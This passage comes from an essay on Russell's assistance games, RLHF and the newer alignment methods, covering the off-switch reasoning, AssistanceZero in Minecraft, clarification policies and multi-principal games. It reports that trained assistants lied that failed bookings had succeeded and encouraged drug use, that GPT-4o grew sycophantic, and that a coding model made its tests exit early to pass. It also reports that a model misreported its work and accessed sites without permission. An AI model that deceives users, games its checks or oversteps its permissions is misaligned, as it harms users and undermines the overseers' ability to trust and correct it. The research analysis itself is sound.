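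Lang and colleagues proved that when raters see less than the machine does, a policy that is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal must do at least one of two things: make its results look better than they are, or sacrifice some true value to make a good impression, for example by filling the logs with needless detail. If developers know what raters believe about the parts they can't see, the comparisons are sometimes enough to recover the true values, but in other realistic cases no amount of data is enough. The problem of the human model arises again here, even though the theory assumes that raters make only the random mistakes included in the formula.

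In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on feedback from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs up or down. In one of the four settings, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking about the weather in New York. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft in users who rewarded it for doing so.

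The assistant still learned this when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it treated everyone else properly, so an ordinary check would probably have missed it. Adding standard safety data to the training barely helped, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but in some cases the assistant learned subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and the researchers had written gullibility into the backgrounds of the vulnerable ones, which made them easier to spot than real people might be. The experiment shows what the incentive can do to a small model, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in products.

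On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

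Both sides of the 2019 argument can cite this episode. Yann LeCun expected companies to notice side effects and correct them, and OpenAI noticed and corrected its model's flattery within days. But the flattery reached the public because the company relied on measurements closely related to the objective that had caused it, and flattery is an easy failure to notice.

Flattery could still be just a habit. Shah suggested in 2019 that trained networks would act on habits that had gone along with high reward, without working out what would earn it. Højmark and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence against the general form of that view in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted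 one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. A fixed habit would not change with a belief added afterwards, so the later versions seem to have been using what they believed about the grader to decide what to do. It is unclear how far this applies to models with safety training. Results from tests of whether models accept being shut down vary with the model and the wording of the instructions.

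### A return to explicit objectives

From late 2024, the biggest gains in mathematics and programming came from training that needs no raters. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, and the reward is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method in its report on R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for this stage of training because large-scale training tends to exploit their errors.

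This is almost the same as the standard model, because people specify the objective completely and the machine optimises it. It also fails in the way Russell described. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a coding model had learned during training to make a program exit before all its tests had run, which the checker counted as a pass. The checker was more reliable than a human rater at judging whether the tests had passed, but passing them was only a stand-in for working code.

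Developers now combine checkable rewards with human ratings and scores from other models, so no one has written down the full objective in one place. People disagree about whether better checking can keep up. According to Patel, Christiano expects that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

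### Asking for deference in writing

The companies have also begun to tell their models how to behave through long public documents, which come closer to Russell's principles than the reward formulas do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts safety above the model's other values. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part, but it should not undermine the ability of the people legitimately responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect and may have given Claude bad values without Claude knowing it.

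That sounds like Russell's argument from uncertainty, but Anthropic wants Claude to remain committed to deference even when it is confident in its own judgement. Nayebi's scheme of ranking deference first works on the same idea. This is a sensible departure from Russell, because confidence easily removes the incentive to defer in the off-switch game.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Under the versions it published in late 2025, models should ask for clarification when a mistake would have serious consequences, stay within an agreed scope when they act for someone, and never treat avoiding shutdown as a goal of their own. Both companies therefore ask for deference and some uncertainty about what a user means, but neither asks a model to treat the whole of what people want as an unknown it must keep estimating.

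Writing this down does not make a model do it, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but scrapped the release at the end of September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was worse in other ways, because it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) added that a week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

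A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask before it acts, but this model asked less as it grew more capable. That supports Russell's claim that feedback training does not reliably produce the behaviour he wanted, although OpenAI caught the problem before release. The result isn't evidence that his own method would have done better.

### Russell's view since 2023

Russell has never accepted that language models solved the problem. In his 2023 lecture *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, he considered whether a system trained to imitate people might pick up their goals and so become aligned by accident. He answered that it depends on the goal, and concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment." Some goals are common, such as mitigating climate change, where everybody is pleased whoever does the work. Others are indexical, meaning that they refer to the person who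 has them. If Russell wants to drink coffee, he gains nothing from a robot that wants to drink coffee, and a robot that copies somebody's wish to rule the universe is much worse.

This is a sound point about pretraining, which trains a model to predict what people write. It applies less to the finished assistants, because the later stages of training reward them for serving the user. Russell's more recent complaint is about those stages. In an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he said that chatbots learn to please users and may tell them false things they want to hear. He still proposed machines that stay uncertain about their goals, and added that when these machines lack information, they should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's.

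In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he said of the scrapping of GPT-6.1 Astra, "I think it's about time." According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, he called it unattainable to perfectly align a machine with people, so that it would know exactly what they want. He regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it leads people to imagine a job that engineers finish once and then leave alone. He had made the same complaint in the 2023 lecture, arguing that there are whole areas of life in which nobody has had the experience to form preferences. His position restates his second principle, although The Information's headline makes it sound as though he had given up.

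His views on regulation have moved further. When Congressman John Delaney once asked him what law to pass, he in effect advised waiting, and in 2020 he still thought a ban premature. He did favour an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for algorithms, which would test recommender systems on groups of users before release. By September 2023, he was complaining that the technology sector had delayed regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). In October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A year later, InternetUA reports, he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and argued instead for mandatory state certification, like that required of passenger aircraft before they fly.

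Certification extends his 2020 idea from recommender systems to AI models in general. The ban is a change of position, since it would stop one line of work until somebody knows how to do it safely. He told Handelsblatt in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that developers should have to prove that such systems are safe and benefit people, but conceded that it is hard to say exactly what "safe" means for AI, whereas for an aircraft it is fairly simple. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he put the acceptable chance of human extinction somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. No test of a model's behaviour comes close to establishing a number that small, so a regulator who took it literally would need proofs about how the system works, which nobody can yet supply for a large neural network.

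## Can assistance games train the assistants people use today?

The day before his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Russell sent his publisher the fourth edition of his textbook. He had rewritten the opening chapters to reject the standard model in favour of his own, but he admitted in the interview that all the technical material was still "under the old model". The search algorithms assumed a known goal, and the planning methods assumed a known reward function. He said his group would try to fill this gap over the next few years, but he expected the work to be hard because researchers had not yet agreed on simple cases to start from. Nobody can prove theorems about an open-ended conversation, so somebody first has to specify what the human and the machine each do.

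A progress report by CHAI (2020) listed several variants of the game with one person and one machine. In some, the machine obeys only partly. In others, people are unsure of their own preferences or give noisy, partial rewards. A few early trials used real people. CHAI (2022) repeated this list and cited the 2020 report for details. The centre's later work includes the off-switch results on private information, an assistant for the video game Minecraft, and a learning algorithm with proven guarantees. A student could not yet use these results to build a general assistant, as they could use the rest of the textbook to build a route planner.

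### Why the method stayed small

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Russell's group, gives two reasons. The machine has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have, which is computationally intractable in general. It also needs an accurate model of how people behave, and earlier work mostly used simulated people who planned much better than real ones.

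Rohin Shah has another objection, which faster planning would not remove. Training a neural network amounts to searching a vast space of programs for one that scores well. The resulting program does the reasoning, and designers control only how it behaves on the inputs they train it on. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and designers have no way to choose between them. One might keep track of what the person could want and ask when it is unsure, while another has only learned to ask in familiar situations. Shah likes assistance games as a framework and would be keen to develop them if advanced AI were coming from explicit planning or search. Russell did expect the field to return to systems of that kind, so his remedy suited a kind of AI that has not become dominant.

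One reply is that the game can still define the training objective. Designers can put a network in simulated conversations with a user whose goal it can't see, and reward it for achieving that goal. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, did this at Google, though they didn't call it an assistance game. Their simulated user asks something ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, and privately knows whether it means the men's or the women's team. The assistant may guess, answer both versions, or ask. Its reward is

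$$\text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot (\text{questions asked}) - \beta \cdot (\text{words in the answer}),$$

so a question is worth asking when it should raise accuracy by more than $\alpha$. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, training favoured whichever sequence of moves did best on average across all the possible meanings. The trained model, a version of Google's small Gemma 2, adjusted its behaviour to the costs it was given, including costs it had never seen in training. Models that were only told the costs in a prompt did not adjust properly, even when they reasoned step by step.

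This answers about half of Shah's objection. Training can make a network ask when asking raises its score, but the off-switch theorem is about a machine that defers because of how it reasons. A high score doesn't show that the network reasons that way, or that it will defer in situations unlike those in training.

Other researchers have stopped trying to infer goals. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a page in an online survey of safety research, lists five recent papers, and two describe how to train assistants without inferring rewards. Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of the assistance game, co-wrote both. In one, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a coding assistant uses a language model's uncertainty to find the points where a programmer has a real decision to make, and learns to get the programmer to those points faster. This avoids the problem of learning what the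 programmer wants, but it also abandons that part of Russell's proposal.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues built the first assistance game with a realistically large set of goals. A person tries to build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to dig out a foundation that the person has outlined, but a lot to add the final decorations.

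Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that builds houses easily when it knows the plan. With the plan hidden, it learned to do almost nothing. The shared reward depends on the human's moves as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong, so early in training the assistant mainly learned that placing blocks loses points. They then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing the right blocks. This version built 7% of the house, but it was no longer playing an assistance game. They warned that the change could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can act instead.

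Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The network reads the history of play and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- a probability for each type of block at each place in the finished house
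- a probability for each action the human might take next.

AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant isn't told what its partner will do or which blocks will score, so AssistanceZero predicts both and uses the predictions in its search. After each batch of games, training pushes the network's action probabilities towards the moves that came out best in the search and corrects its predictions against the target house and the moves the human actually made.

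All this needs a simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded only 18 sessions by five people, half of them with an experienced player helping. They compared three main kinds of human model, here with the share of the house each had built working alone:

| Human model | After 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plays to maximise reward (AlphaZero) | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 9% | 71% |
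| Imitates, but also plans ahead | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 95% |

The reward-maximiser was far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The pure imitator predicted them well, but its small errors accumulated. The mixed model came closest overall, so they used it to train their final assistant. The main results come from two different simulated humans:

| Simulated human | Assistant | Built by assistant | Human actions |
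|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | None | – | 200 |
| Imitator | Best version of PPO | 7% | 191 |
| Imitator | AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |
| Mixed | None | – | 245 |
| Mixed | Trained to copy an expert helper | 3% | 241 |
| Mixed | AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

After a practice round, real people then built the same house with different helpers in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to copy an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were most impressed by how it responded to correction. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

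This is good evidence that the planning problem is less hopeless than it looked, and that a few hours of play can yield a usable human model for a narrow task. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat current training methods. The copying assistant learned from only about nine sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues ran no full RLHF baseline, because raters would have had to judge single moves, and more than half of an assistant's moves are walking, which is hard to rate as good or bad. They argued that in language models the imitation stage alone often comes close to RLHF, but nobody has shown that this holds in Minecraft.

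The assistant did just as well when it chose its moves from the network's first output, without searching ahead. Without the search, it no longer consulted its explicit predictions about the house when it acted. Training had produced a capable policy whose reasoning the designers could not read, which is the situation Shah described in objecting.

### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to do the same for chatbots, but they haven't tested it. Messages would be the actions, and the reward parameters would be written descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play the user, and another would see the task description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the simulated user can't see. An assistant that fooled the user would still fail with the judge.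 The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions whenever the task was too complicated to explain in one message.

The scheme would probably reduce the incentive to please a poorly informed rater. But the assistant would then be trained to maximize the judge's score, and it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes just as models exploit a reward model. The simulated user also has to resemble real users, who change the subject, forget what they asked for and give up.

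Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, took a different route in September 2026. Their system, REVOIR, does no training. It wraps an ordinary language model in a procedure that decides when to ask. The model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then imagines the user's answers to a possible question, and estimates how much better its action would be after hearing them. The system asks only if

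$$V_{\text{ask}} > V_{\text{act}},$$

where $V_{\text{ask}}$ is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and replying. $V_{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting now, including anything the assistant would learn if the user corrected it.

Suppose an assistant is 60% sure which of two versions of a document a user wants. The right version is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking first reduces the value by $c$. If the assistant has only one chance, acting is worth 0.6 and asking is worth $1-c$, so it should ask whenever $c$ is less than 0.4. If the user can reject a wrong version and then get the right one, and this correction reduces the value by $k$, acting is worth $0.6 + 0.4(1-k)$, or $1-0.4k$. When $c$ and $k$ are both 0.1, acting first is better, at 0.96 against 0.9. Acting first would be fine for a draft letter but terrible for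 deleting files, where no correction is possible.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where the user has hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR, probably because it used the answers less well. Still, REVOIR missed more than 40% of the preferences, and the users were simulated. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can't plan a series of questions that are useful only together.

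In a separate test on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models rarely asked for clarification when their reasoning effort was set above low. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve their answers to whatever they assumed the user meant. More reasoning therefore does not automatically produce the humility Russell wanted. REVOIR avoids part of Shah's objection because its designers choose the rule for asking, but a language model still generates its list of possible meanings and its hypothetical answers. If the list omits what the user actually meant, the system may not ask about it.

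None of this work has put an assistant trained in an assistance game into public use. Laidlaw and colleagues left language models for future work, Berant and colleagues trained research models, and REVOIR changes how an existing model is used. AI companies disclose only part of their training methods, so some may already train with simulated users with hidden goals. That would bring their training closer to Russell's proposal, though it would not by itself make a model uncertain about everything people want.

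### What the theory can now guarantee

Two papers from July 2026 supply some of the theorems Russell said were missing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, gives the first provably efficient way for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, the pair achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

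The result assumes that the human also follows a suitable learning algorithm, and that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the machine in the original game never does. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but their sequence is fixed before play begins. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants, which was Russell's worry about recommender systems. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved fundamental limits on learning when preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

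*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games in which a single human action can settle the goal. In its example, a person and a robot each have one block left to add to a small tower. One design needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot starts 80% sure of the other design. If the person places a block at the side, a robot that takes the move literally reasons that someone who wanted the other design would have done the same half the time. Its belief in the correct design rises only from 20% to about 33%, so it puts its own block on top and ruins the tower. The person could not have prevented this, because starting on top would have been no better.

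A robot does better if it expects people to choose their moves with its reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the mixed design could equally well have started on top, so a block at the side can signal the other design. The paper proves that, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational, one round of this reasoning is optimal whenever every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside. But a real person who wanted the mixed design and happened to start at the side would get the wrong tower. The paper responds that such a robot at least reacts more readily to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

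### Is there one set of preferences to learn?

In all these experiments, someone wrote down the goal beforehand: a blueprint, one meaning of a question, or a list of kitchen preferences. People may not have such well-defined goals. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that assistance games assume a person's values are a hidden utility function, which is the very point in dispute. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on principle, on a whim, out of conformity or by mistake, and more records of the same choices won't show which.

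Even perfect knowledge of someone's values might not yield a ranking of outcomes. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin was right, no value of $\theta$ is the true one. A machine could leave some options unranked, but when it has to act it must weigh them somehow, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and it can't ask about everything.

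Russell replies to the first point that what people do differs from what they prefer. He told Wiblin that humanity is making the climate worse, but that nobody prefers a mostly uninhabitable Earth. Machines could help people notice such gaps and act more consistently. This is a reasonable aim, but it depends heavily on the machine's model of the human. Someone who cares about the climate but fails to act on it may take the same flights and car journeys as someone who doesn't care. What people say about their choices helps to distinguish the two, and Russell counts speech as behaviour. But the machine must still decide when to believe what people say over what they do, and the theory includes no method for deciding this.

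Berlin's point is harder to answer, but how much it matters depends on what the machine is used for. An assistant can learn which milk someone likes without deciding how much liberty is worth in units of equality, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often good enough for limited, supervised tools. *The Specification Trap* mainly criticizes specifications that have stopped changing. An assistance-game machine partly avoids this criticism because it keeps revising its estimate of $\theta$, but it never revises the assumption that a fixed $\theta$ exists. The objection is therefore strongest against powerful, long-lived machines that make large decisions with little supervision, the machines Russell most wanted to make safe.

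### Whose preferences?

Even if each person has stable preferences, a machine that affects many people needs a way to combine their preferences. Wiblin's summary of *Human Compatible* describes problems with the obvious options. If everyone has a machine that serves only its owner, people who care little about others gain an advantage, and a clever machine will find loopholes in any law meant to restrain it. If the machines serve everyone equally, they may leave their owners to help people in Somalia who need them more, so few customers would buy one. Russell concluded that the answer was not obvious. He has more recently suggested that machines lacking information should put humanity's interests ahead of the user's, but this doesn't explain how to work out what humanity's interests are.

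People would also have a reason to mislead the machine. By Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, any deterministic way of choosing among three or more possible outcomes either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting what they want. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to discourage this in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In their game, people first work for their own benefit while the machine watches, and then the machine acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Anyone who wants to mislead it has to do some work that benefits them less.

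Later that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper, showed that people's work reveals their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the rewards. Suppose that by pretending to have different preferences, someone loses 2 points in each round she works and gains 5 in each round the machine works. If she works for 30 rounds and the machine for 10, she loses 60 points and gains 50, so she does better by being honest. If the machine works for 30 rounds and she works for 10, she loses 20 and gains 150, so she does better by pretending. The incentive to be honest is therefore weakest when machines do most of the work, which is the future Russell expects. The method also adds up different people's payoffs as if they were in the same units, but there is no agreed way to measure them.
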